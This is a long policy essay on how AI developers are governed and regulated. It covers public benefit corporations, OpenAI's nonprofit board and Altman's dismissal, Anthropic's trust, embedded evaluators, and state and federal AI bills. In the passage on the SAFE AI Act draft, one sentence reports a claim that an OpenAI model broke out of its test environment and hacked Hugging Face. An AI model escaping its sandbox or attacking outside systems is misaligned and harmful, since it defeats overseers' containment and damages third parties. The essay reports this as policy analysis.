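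Stockholders can qualify to sue much more easily once a company lists on a stock exchange. In a private company worth $800bn, they need $16bn of shares between them. In a listed one, they need only $2m, which a small foundation could afford. The lower threshold now applies to Anthropic, which raised a record $81.3bn when it listed in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). But Delaware's courts have apparently never held that directors breached the balancing duty. Few stockholders want to sue a board for caring too much about profit, and those who think it cares too little face the same lenient test.

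States are also making it harder to pursue other suits against corporate insiders. Renta (2025), in *Who Will Control AI?*, describes Delaware, Nevada and Texas as competing to attract companies by offering founders and managers more protection from stockholders.

Defenders of the public benefit corporation usually argue that it lets directors lawfully turn down profit. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis on Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Gadinis says that even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate, his offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duty to stockholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed the effect on public debate against the price.

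That freedom is valuable when someone wants to buy the company. It adds less in ordinary business, where courts rarely second-guess any board and directors who want to delay a risky product can argue that an accident would hurt the owners too. The pressure to release the product comes mainly from rivals, customers and investors, and the legal form does not reduce that pressure. Anthropic accepted part of this objection in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which explained that the law permits directors to balance other interests with those of stockholders but does not make them accountable to anyone besides stockholders.

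There is little experience to settle the question. The listed public benefit corporations that Ortutay names, including the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than either AI developer, and their products are not expected to cause a catastrophe.

### OpenAI's nonprofit and the dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with no stockholders. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Its 2018 charter said that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". OpenAI also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. Keeping that promise could require OpenAI to give up its entire business, but OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival qualifies.

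Donations did not cover the cost of training large models, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control and capped investors' returns. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would get anything beyond that. Unlike Croly's graduated tax, the cap took nothing below that limit and everything above it, so it could hardly affect decisions in the early years. OpenAI dropped the cap in 2025, when the company's value had risen enough that the cap might soon have mattered.

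The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit used their power over the business in November 2023, when they dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, and within five days the board agreed to take him back. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the directors dismissed him partly because of safety concerns. A law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI's new board attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to product safety concerns.

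Whatever the motive, the board's decision to remove Altman is the clearest example of directors using a duty to the public against the wishes of investors, and it lasted less than a week. The directors were acting within their legal powers, but a charter that gives a board control of the stock cannot make the staff work for that board. The company's value lay largely in people who could leave, and many of them were about to sell shares at a price that depended on Altman staying.

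According to Gioino's article, Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School argue that such guardians can defeat their own purpose, a danger they call the "Ben & Jerry's risk". When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors decided to stop sales by the company's Israeli licensee. Seven American states withdrew nearly $1bn of pension money from Unilever, and its shares fell by more than a fifth in six months. The following year Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to the brand in Israel and the territories it controls, the outcome the directors had tried to prevent. At OpenAI, Fried points out, Altman stayed, the directors who had worried about safety lost their seats, and prominent safety researchers left.

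The comparison gives reason to doubt that legal power is enough. It is weaker evidence that guardians make matters worse, because it rests on only two cases and other factors may explain the outcomes. Unilever also sells soap, soup and deodorant, so problems elsewhere in its business could have lowered its share price. Some of OpenAI's safety researchers might have left even if the board had never challenged Altman.

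### The terms two attorneys general set

In 2024 OpenAI proposed to remove the business from the nonprofit's control. State attorneys general supervise charities on behalf of their beneficiaries, a check that ordinary public benefit corporations do not face. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Attorneys general Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California pressed OpenAI to change the plan. In 2025 it agreed to turn the business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would still control.

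This time the duty did change a decision despite financial pressure, and the change has lasted so far. OpenAI had wanted a structure that would make it easier to raise capital, but it gave up an important part of that structure because a public official could object to the transaction. The officials did not get everything their critics wanted, since investors now hold ordinary shares with no cap on profit and the nonprofit owns only about a quarter of the company.

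Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI's nonprofit appoints and can remove the directors of its business. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, and the committee's chair may not sit on the board of the business. OpenAI must publish an annual progress report and make its senior staff available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. It must also give 21 days' notice before changing the mission, selling control or moving its headquarters out of California. The attorney general can hire experts to examine such a change at the nonprofit's expense, and a San Francisco court settles disputes.

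The rule on safety is stricter than Delaware's balancing duty, as a hypothetical case shows. Delaying a new model by three months would cost a developer $5bn in profit. The directors believe the delay would remove a 1% chance of an accident causing $1,000bn of damage, of which the company would have to pay at most $100bn. The expected damage to everyone is

1% × $1,000bn = $10bn

and the company's own share of it is $1bn.

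| Type of company | What directors weigh | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporation, counting only owners' money | $5bn lost by waiting against $1bn saved | Release |
| Public benefit corporation | $5bn lost against $10bn saved, with whatever weights seem reasonable | Either |
| OpenAI, on a safety question | $10bn saved | Delay |

Only OpenAI's rule requires the delay, and it applies only if the directors agree that the question is one of safety. Even then, the mission also covers the good that AI can do, so directors who thought patients and students would gain more than $10bn from having the model sooner could release it and still claim to have followed the rule.

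The arrangement has other weak points. Nearly every director of the nonprofit also sits on the board of the business, so they are largely supervising themselves. Fried told Gioino that Altman had selected the current board and that its members were no more constrained than the directors of 2023. The nonprofit could also give up the special shares that give it control, and California would be entitled to notice of a change of control but would not automatically have a veto. Financial pressure to release models has also grown. Fortune (2025) reported that, as part of the restructuring, OpenAI contracted to buy another $250bn of cloud services from Microsoft, and a model it does not release brings in no revenue to pay for them. Fried thinks OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to relax the terms if they get in the way of a stock market listing.

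Even so, these terms come closer than Delaware's statute to what Berle demanded, because they name an official who can go to court without owning shares.

### Musk's lawsuit, and the duty xAI dropped

Musk sued to enforce OpenAI's original promise. He had co-founded the nonprofit and given it $38m, and he accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning it into a business worth $800bn. His lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jury, "You can't steal a charity". According to the Daily Journal, Molo compared the case to a museum's gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's gifts came with no conditions and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind.

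On May 18, 2026, after deliberating for about two hours, nine jurors in Oakland found that Musk had sued too late, so they never decided whether anyone had stolen the charity. The law allowed three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk called the outcome a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder (2026). The appeal may be difficult, because the date by which he should have sued is a question of fact, and the judge said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury (Fortune (2026)).

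Donors are poorly placed to protect a charity's purpose. A nonprofit can change over many years through steps that each look reasonable, and a donor has to decide which one justifies a lawsuit before the deadline to sue passes. Musk also owned a competitor, so OpenAI could easily answer his complaint by pointing to his competing interest.

That competitor, xAI, had quietly given up a similar duty. Musk founded it in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of the form. CNBC reported in August 2025, from state records, that xAI had ended this status by May 2024, a few months after Musk first sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission. The change left xAI's directors with an ordinary company's duties, and no attorney general had to approve it, because xAI had never been a charity. The duty had probably not changed any of xAI's decisions unless it had been costing the company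 money, in which case ending it was an inexpensive solution.

A Delaware company can leave the form almost as easily. Unless its charter requires more, it needs only a board resolution and a majority of the stockholders' votes.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic was a public benefit corporation from the start, but its lawyers knew that this would not be enough. They added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains. Its five trustees have no financial stake in the company, and they hold a special class of stock that pays nothing but lets them elect directors, at first a few and eventually a majority. Trustees who care about the public benefit can therefore choose directors who do too, which matters a good deal because the law lets directors strike almost any balance they like between profit and the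 public benefit.

The trustees choose their own successors. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four trustees and one empty seat as of October 2026. The four are Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI risk, thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

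The company's listing reduced the trust's power. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, describes the trust as "generally" able to elect and remove the directors who make up a majority of the board. But Ortutay found that for one of those four seats, the trust nominates the director and the board's nominating committee must agree to the appointment or removal. The founders will probably control that committee. The earlier arrangement in this table comes from *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

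| Who chooses the seven directors | Before the listing | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| The trust alone | 4 | 3 |
| The trust, with the nominating committee's consent | 0 | 1 |
| Stockholders | 3 | 3 |

After the listing, a single share held by the seven founders carries 50.1% of the stockholders' vote. The founders can therefore fill the last three seats and reject any candidate for the fourth. The trust can still appoint three directors and challenge a management that ignored its mission. But it cannot replace a majority of the board if the founders object, and Gadinis adds that it has no say in everyday decisions.

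Other people can also overrule the trust. Before the listing, a large enough majority of investors could abolish it and remove its directors, according to Fried. He considers this an advantage over OpenAI's design because guardians who know that investors can dismiss them will push for safety without going so far that they provoke a revolt. But investors are most likely to revolt over the restraint that costs them most, which may be the one the public needs. Though loops could not find the investors' power in the company's charter, loops supposed that it was in the trust's own agreement, which Anthropic has not published. Mowshowitz writes that under the new structure, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

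Public investors have even less influence. Lichtenberg quotes the filing's warning that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any stockholder vote. This protects the mission, since no hedge fund can buy enough votes to make Anthropic release a dangerous model, but it also leaves the managers largely safe from both groups that might discipline them. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, so they have less to gain from putting profit first, but they would keep their votes. Dodd hoped for managers of this kind, but Berle would have asked who could remove them. The founders' share lapses only when, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven have remained in the company that holds it. The trust's power has no end date, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once the founders' share lapses.

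The duty does not seem to have alarmed investors. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's legal form might lead some of them to pay less for the stock, yet the share sale was the largest ever. Perhaps they would have paid even more for a company without the duty. Or perhaps they read the filing as Mowshowitz did. He concluded that Anthropic would slow the development of more powerful AI only if the whole industry did. There is a serious argument for this position, because a careful company that stops alone may lose its lead to a less careful one. But it is also the most profitable position, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether the duty has any effect.

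Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in 2026 is better evidence, since it put government business at risk. An ordinary company could lawfully have refused too, by arguing that its reputation with staff and customers was worth more than the contract. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation made the refusal easier to defend against stockholders, but it did not require the directors to refuse.

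Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that even if a company's founders and trustees are conscientious, people will ask by what right it sets rules for what millions of them can say or find out, and the company cannot answer by pointing to a good record. His example is Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Its careful procedures can make individual decisions fairer, but they cannot justify Meta's power to make them. A trust whose members choose one another has the same problem, however distinguished they are. Abiri proposes bringing the companies' own rules under public law and giving the people affected a way to challenge them. The history of the FCC suggests that this would not guarantee wiser decisions about AI, but it would let voters replace the people responsible for bad ones.

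### Evaluators inside the companies

All of these duties depend on someone knowing what happens inside the company. A director who relies on managers for information can hardly tell whether a model is safe, and a stockholder or attorney general knows even less. In the autumn of 2026, both developers began to give outsiders inside access.

On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given much the same access as an employee has to six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

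OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. All four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. These powers have legitimate uses, such as keeping trade secrets or instructions for misusing a model out of a report, but they also give the company some influence over when the public hears bad news and how much of it.

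The evaluators are only partly like bank examiners, whom Croly also took as a model. They have no statute to enforce and no power to intervene. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, whereas a national bank cannot send its examiners away, and no federal law prevents either developer from letting its agreements lapse. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back may soften a report without being asked. But METR can publish its findings, which bank examiners must keep confidential, and OpenAI would find it awkward to expel one of four assessors just after a critical report.

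Publication could also make the older duties easier to enforce. If METR warned that a model was dangerous and Anthropic released it anyway, a stockholder with $2m of shares could cite the warning in court, but would still have to show that no sensible person would have approved the release. At OpenAI, the California attorney general could use a similar report to argue that the directors had let money influence a safety decision, which the 2025 agreement forbids.

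## Laws, bills and utility rules for AI developers (2023 to 2026)

Statutes bind developers, unlike evaluations that depend on a developer's invitation. Illinois has joined California, New York and the European Union in adopting laws aimed at frontier AI developers, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three serious proposals for a federal law.

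Nearly all of these measures concern the risk that a model could kill many people or destroy a great deal of property. They leave developers free to decide what to charge, which customers to serve and whose work to replace. Scholars who worry about those decisions have turned to the rules that once governed railroads and telephone companies.

### Duties already in law

California's legislature first passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to assess their models' risks, adopt safeguards and submit to outside audits before a release (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). It would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill but said the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which relies mainly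 on disclosure.

SB 53's main duties apply to companies with more than $500m of annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. These companies must publish and follow a framework explaining how they measure and limit catastrophic risk. A catastrophe means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1bn of damage. The companies must also publish a report on each new model, and may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic risks. They must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

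New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the state then amended it to resemble California's law. From January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, members of Congress objected that the Act makes New York a national regulator because it covers any model that people use there. They are roughly right, since nobody will train a separate model for New York. But Congress could have replaced the state's rule with its own at any time and had not done so.

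The European Union's AI Act reaches further, presuming that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, carries "systemic risk", whatever the developer's revenue. The developer must test the model, including by simulating attacks on it, reduce the serious risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a voluntary code that explains how to comply, while Meta refused. The European Commission can demand access to a model to test it and, if necessary, order its removal from the European market.

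*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says these laws are starting to converge on published safety frameworks. Because the states have copied one another's definitions, AI developers have so far had less trouble with contradictory state orders than the railroads Croly described.

The fines differ much more. This table compares the largest ones with Anthropic's revenue of $17bn in the third quarter of 2026, or about $7.7m an hour.

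| Law | Largest fine | Time Anthropic takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1m per violation | 8 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1m, then $3m for later violations | 23 minutes |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or €15m if that is more | 11 days |

In 1906 a railroad that defied one order for a year could forfeit $1.8m, more than California's maximum penalty for a violation today, even without adjusting for inflation. The European fine is also smaller than it looks, because the Commission calculates it from the previous year's revenue. A company whose revenue has grown tenfold since then would pay only 0.3% of its current annual revenue, or about one day's sales.

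Besides California's fine, a listed company such as Anthropic could face lawsuits from investors if it had misled them about following its published framework. The investors' losses could be thousands of times larger than the fine.

The bigger weakness of SB 53 is that each company writes the promises it can be fined for breaking, which gives it a reason to promise less or to word its promises less clearly. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and its framework seemed to call for extra safeguards that the group said were missing. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it needed those safeguards only for a model that could also work alone for long periods. Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

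Regulators elsewhere have had little time to enforce their rules. Developers' duties under New York's law have not begun, and the European Commission gained the power to fine these developers only in August 2026, a year after their duties started.

### Three bills in Congress

Federal officials have regulated frontier AI without a statute written for that purpose. When Rep. Lieu's office announced a bill to require an off switch for advanced AI, it said the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two Anthropic models with strong hacking abilities. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the Trump administration's approach by December as in effect a licensing system, in which developers needed approval before a release. The White House had also given developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Developers can hardly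 know in advance what the government will demand under such improvised rules.

The main proposal in the House of Representatives began as the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft set a civil penalty of $1m per violation, the same as California's. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws.

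In July Obernolte and Trahan replaced it with the FRONTIER Act. The Foundation for American Innovation, which favoured the bill, explained that it would override only new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. Trahan later revised the bill so that it would not override stronger state laws at all, and Obernolte had not added his name to the revision by December. The main benefit developers could gain from federal legislation was one national rule in place of many state ones, and within six months none of the three leading proposals still included it.

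The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as Obernolte introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, contains an unusually explicit public-interest standard. Under it, a developer's precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", considering the likelihood and size of both.

The definition is less demanding than it sounds because it compares total benefits with total risk and does not consider whether one more precaution would be worthwhile. Suppose a model would bring benefits of $100bn and carries an expected catastrophic loss of $60bn, which a $1bn safeguard would cut to $10bn. The model meets the definition without the safeguard because $100bn is more than $60bn. SB 1047 would have required reasonable care, and a company that refused to spend $1bn to prevent $50bn of expected harm would have had trouble showing that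 it had taken such care.

The July bill also counted only harm from a single incident, as the state laws do. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the earlier draft had no such limit. If a model helped a thousand unconnected criminals steal $2m each, the victims would lose $2bn, but no single incident would come close to the $1bn threshold. The definition also excluded the federal government's lawful activity, so the Act would not have protected the public from a lawful military use of AI, however risky.

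The two other proposals are newer. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, who published an outline in November. Hashim and colleagues compare the three proposals, which would all put a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

Politico published Anthropic's own draft bill in October. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill then before Congress. Anthropic conceded that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite that part.

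| Proposal | Who tests the model | What decides whether the developer can release it | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verifiers | The government can block a dangerous model, but sets no binding safety standards | Remain |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | The government must approve it first | Remain |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the company | It must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it | Remain |
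| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators without a licence | The government can stop it only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court | Some overridden |

The burden of proof matters most when tests are inconclusive, as they often will be for a new kind of model. If evaluators cannot tell whether a model would help an amateur make a dangerous virus, a licensing law like the MONITOR Act lets the official withhold approval until the answer is known. Anthropic's draft would let the developer release the model, because an uncertain danger cannot be proved imminent. The government can be wrong in both cases. An unnecessary delay costs the developer sales and keeps a useful tool from patients and engineers, but the developer can still sell the model later, while a virus cannot be recalled once it is released.

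The SAFE AI Act draft goes further than the others, in part by making a developer liable for unintended actions its models take against other people. Lieu's office says OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which could have claimed its losses from OpenAI under such a rule. Unlike a $1m fine, this cost grows with the damage, at least until it exceeds what the developer can pay.

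The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, require developers to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain human oversight. Hashim believes CAISI could use this power to ban fully automated AI research. But most of the draft would take effect only 18 months after it became law, and by then developers will probably have replaced today's models several times. The Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately.

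*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would create a duty of care, let the federal government block models, and override state laws. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed permanently banning artificial superintelligence and creating a Cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

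### Regulating companies instead of models

Most of these laws determine which models they cover by the amount of computation used in training. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argues that this is a poor way to identify dangerous AI. Soon after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by spending more time on each question. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, yet SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it.

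The count is also hard to define. A developer may use one model to write practice problems for another, restart a failed training run halfway through, or try a technique that doesn't help. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to include each of these, and a company near the threshold would have an incentive to argue for leaving them out. If a covered model found a more efficient way to train its successor, the successor might fall below the threshold while being more dangerous.

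Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law cover any company that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing, which would include perhaps five to ten companies in the United States. Americans already supervise banks and insurers at the company level, because their products change faster than statutes can. An inspector could then examine anything relevant inside the company, including how it guards its research secrets and whether an employee could sabotage a safety system. A rule about models would not cover these things, or dangers that appear while a model is still in training.

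This resembles the bank supervision Croly admired, but a bank examiner in 1909 had a statute that defined safe banking. Ball and Ramakrishnan want inspection partly because nobody can yet write an equivalent definition for AI. They think regulation should first help officials and the public learn how large the risks are.

The July FRONTIER Act combined the two approaches. It defined a "large" developer as one that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, taken in over $50m of revenue and spent at least $1bn on AI over three years. Outside verifiers would assess only "very large" developers, those with more than $5bn of revenue and at least $10bn of spending. The bill counted later training as well as the first run, which answers part of Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection. But a laboratory that had spent $20bn but had no revenue would not have qualified as large. Officials could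 raise these thresholds but not lower them, although better methods will probably make dangerous models cheaper to train.

A spending test has a gap too, because it would miss a small firm that adapts someone else's open-weight model for a dangerous purpose. Legislators could cover that case with a separate rule on what people do with models, which Ball and Ramakrishnan accept may be necessary.

### Private inspectors

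Ball proposed in 2025 that private bodies do most of the inspecting. The government would license these bodies, and a developer could choose to join one and meet its standards. In return, courts would not hold the developer liable when customers misused its models. If a body did its job badly, the government could revoke its licence, and its members would lose their protection.

How strict such a body can be depends on what the protection is worth. Suppose a developer expects a 2% chance each year of losing a $5bn lawsuit over misuse. The protection is worth

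2% × $5bn = $100m

a year. The developer will join a body whose standards cost it $20m, but not one that demands $150m of safeguards, even if those safeguards would prevent far more than $150m of harm to other people. If several bodies compete for members, a developer can also pick the cheapest.

The FRONTIER Act's verifiers are a compulsory version of the idea. Fathom, a group that promotes private oversight, praised the bill in statements collected by Capitol Releases, arguing that the law cannot keep up with AI but that a competitive market of verifiers, accountable for results, could. To provide that accountability, the July text would require Commerce to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless the verifier had warned of the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This gives verifiers a strong reason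 to look for problems, but also a reason to recommend unnecessary fixes to protect their licences.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which criticises a similar blueprint, questions building a market of assessors from scratch for roughly five developers when a government team might be faster and more independent. It adds that a mandatory pre-release test is only as strong as CAISI's staff and tools. Private firms can pay engineers more than the government can, so legislators who choose public inspectors also have to find the money to hire them.

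### Equal access, separation and price rules

None of this helps a small business that depends on one developer's API. Narechania and Sitaraman, who described the industry's four layers, want to adapt railroad and utility law to AI. Dominant chip and cloud companies would have to serve customers on equal terms, and the government could bar a company in one layer from owning businesses in another. It could also regulate prices or create public competitors. Some of these tools suit a product that changes every few months much better than others.

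Price rules suit it worst. Suppose the market price for a given level of ability halves every six months and a rate case takes a year. If the commission starts with a price of $10, the market price will be $2.50 when it finishes, and its $10 ceiling will protect nobody. Rate-of-return regulation has a further problem, because the regulator has to guess how long a model will stay useful. Suppose a model costs $5bn to train and the regulator allows a 10% return. In the first year, leaving aside running costs, the developer may collect

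if the model lasts one year: $5bn + $0.5bn = $5.5bn

if it lasts two years: $2.5bn + $0.5bn = $3bn

Under the rule, lawyers would argue over the lifespan of models, as they once argued over the value of railroads. The rule would also reward a developer for buying more chips than it needed, the kind of overinvestment that Averch and Johnson predicted for telephone companies.

Equal-access rules last longer than price regulation because officials don't have to work out the right price. They only have to compare how a company treats similar customers, and they can make the same comparison for new models. For an API, the rule could also require a developer to give notice, reasons and a chance to appeal before cutting off a business, which would help people whose livelihoods depend on its model.

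An AI developer sometimes should not serve every customer. In April 2026 Anthropic offered its Mythos model only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking abilities, and a strict equal-access rule would have forbidden this. The law could let a developer refuse a customer for a stated safety reason that an official can check afterwards, but some developers would probably use that exception against competitors. Equal access therefore fits cloud computing and older models better than the newest and most dangerous ones.

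A ban on owning several layers of an industry also keeps working when the product changes, because it concerns ownership. In 1906 Congress used such a ban to stop railroads from favouring their own coal. Trahan told a House committee in December 2025 that Congress should "curtail vertical integration" and require digital services to work with one another (Trahan (2025)). The FRONTIER Act, which she later sponsored, deals with catastrophic risk instead. One difficulty with such a ban is that Microsoft, Amazon and Google pay for much of frontier AI with profits from other businesses. If they could no longer own or invest in developers, the cloud companies might treat customers more fairly, but customers might have fewer good models to choose from.

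A public competitor could restrain prices without a rate case, since customers would not pay a private supplier much more than the public one charged. California's SB 53 set up a group to plan such a competitor, a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Because AI chips wear out or become obsolete quickly, the legislature would have to keep paying for new ones.

### The request to slow down together

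In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, it asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Some developers later sought an antitrust exemption that the Trump administration called "moat-digging".

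An agreement among competitors to delay better products is legally risky because it restricts trade, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineers' association that forbade its members to bid against one another on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings and bridges. The Court held that the Sherman Act does not allow the defence that competition itself is unreasonable, and said such arguments should be made to Congress.

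Companies have also misused this kind of cooperation. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay installing them. The carmakers settled without admitting it.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the developers' request "a ruse" and suggest a way to organise safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. Their suspicion is reasonable, but the request does not reveal the developers' motive, because even sincere developers would need legal permission.

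The Defense Production Act, under which the government places priority orders, already provides a narrower instrument. It gives companies some protection from antitrust suits when they cooperate on national defence. The Attorney General must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose, and officials supervise the companies' meetings and keep records. A similar arrangement for AI could let developers share test results and agree on a pause while forbidding them to discuss prices or customers.

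If Congress gave CAISI the pacing power in the SAFE AI Act draft, developers would not need an agreement, because all of them would have to obey CAISI's orders, including any company that had refused to join the others.

### Whose rules would they be?

In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many other groups signed a letter to Senate leaders asking Congress to empower "the government, not AI companies", to set binding standards. The same day, *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026), published in Croly's old magazine, *The New Republic*, made a similar case in terms of regulatory capture. Noah thought President Trump was a fool to say that AI needed no regulation, but he warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

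Two cases support the charge, and both fit Stigler's theory of regulation. According to CSIS, OpenAI openly favoured licences for powerful models a few years ago, when it was already one of the few companies able to obtain them. Anthropic wrote a bill that would have given it a weaker regulator than the main alternative would have.

Defenders of the bills can point to the spending thresholds. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a start-up had no duties as a large developer until it had spent $1bn, so compliance costs could hardly have kept anyone out of the industry. A licence for every developer would be a more serious barrier, especially if the government were slow to grant it. The strongest current proposals also include provisions that a captured Congress would have left out, such as liability for what models do and evaluators the company did not choose.

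Anthropic's draft shows only what the company wanted, and Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires more than that. Congress has not passed the draft, and between June and December the House proposals moved against the developers' wishes on state laws. The negotiations over the final text will be a stronger test of capture, because members will conduct them away from the publicity that made Anthropic revise its draft.

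### What a commission may still do

Recent Supreme Court decisions limit the kind of regulator that Congress can create. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) began when a federal agency told herring fishermen to pay for the government observers on their boats, although the statute was unclear about who should pay. For forty years judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, but the Court told them to decide for themselves what the law means.

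The SAFE AI Act draft would put government observers inside AI companies, so it should state who pays for them and who decides what "unacceptably dangerous" means. The Supreme Court said that Congress can still give an agency discretion, for instance by telling it to regulate what is "appropriate" or "reasonable". Judges also defer to an agency's factual findings when evidence supports them, such as whether a model can break into a power station's computers. An AI regulator would lose in court most often where it had filled a gap that Congress left in the law.

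*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) was more favorable to commissions. Congress had told the FCC to make telephone companies pay for service to rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries, without fixing the amount. An advocacy group argued that this gave away Congress's power to tax. The Court disagreed, ruling six to three that Congress had given the FCC enough guidance. A statute requiring an AI commission to keep a model's catastrophic risk below its benefits would probably survive the same test.

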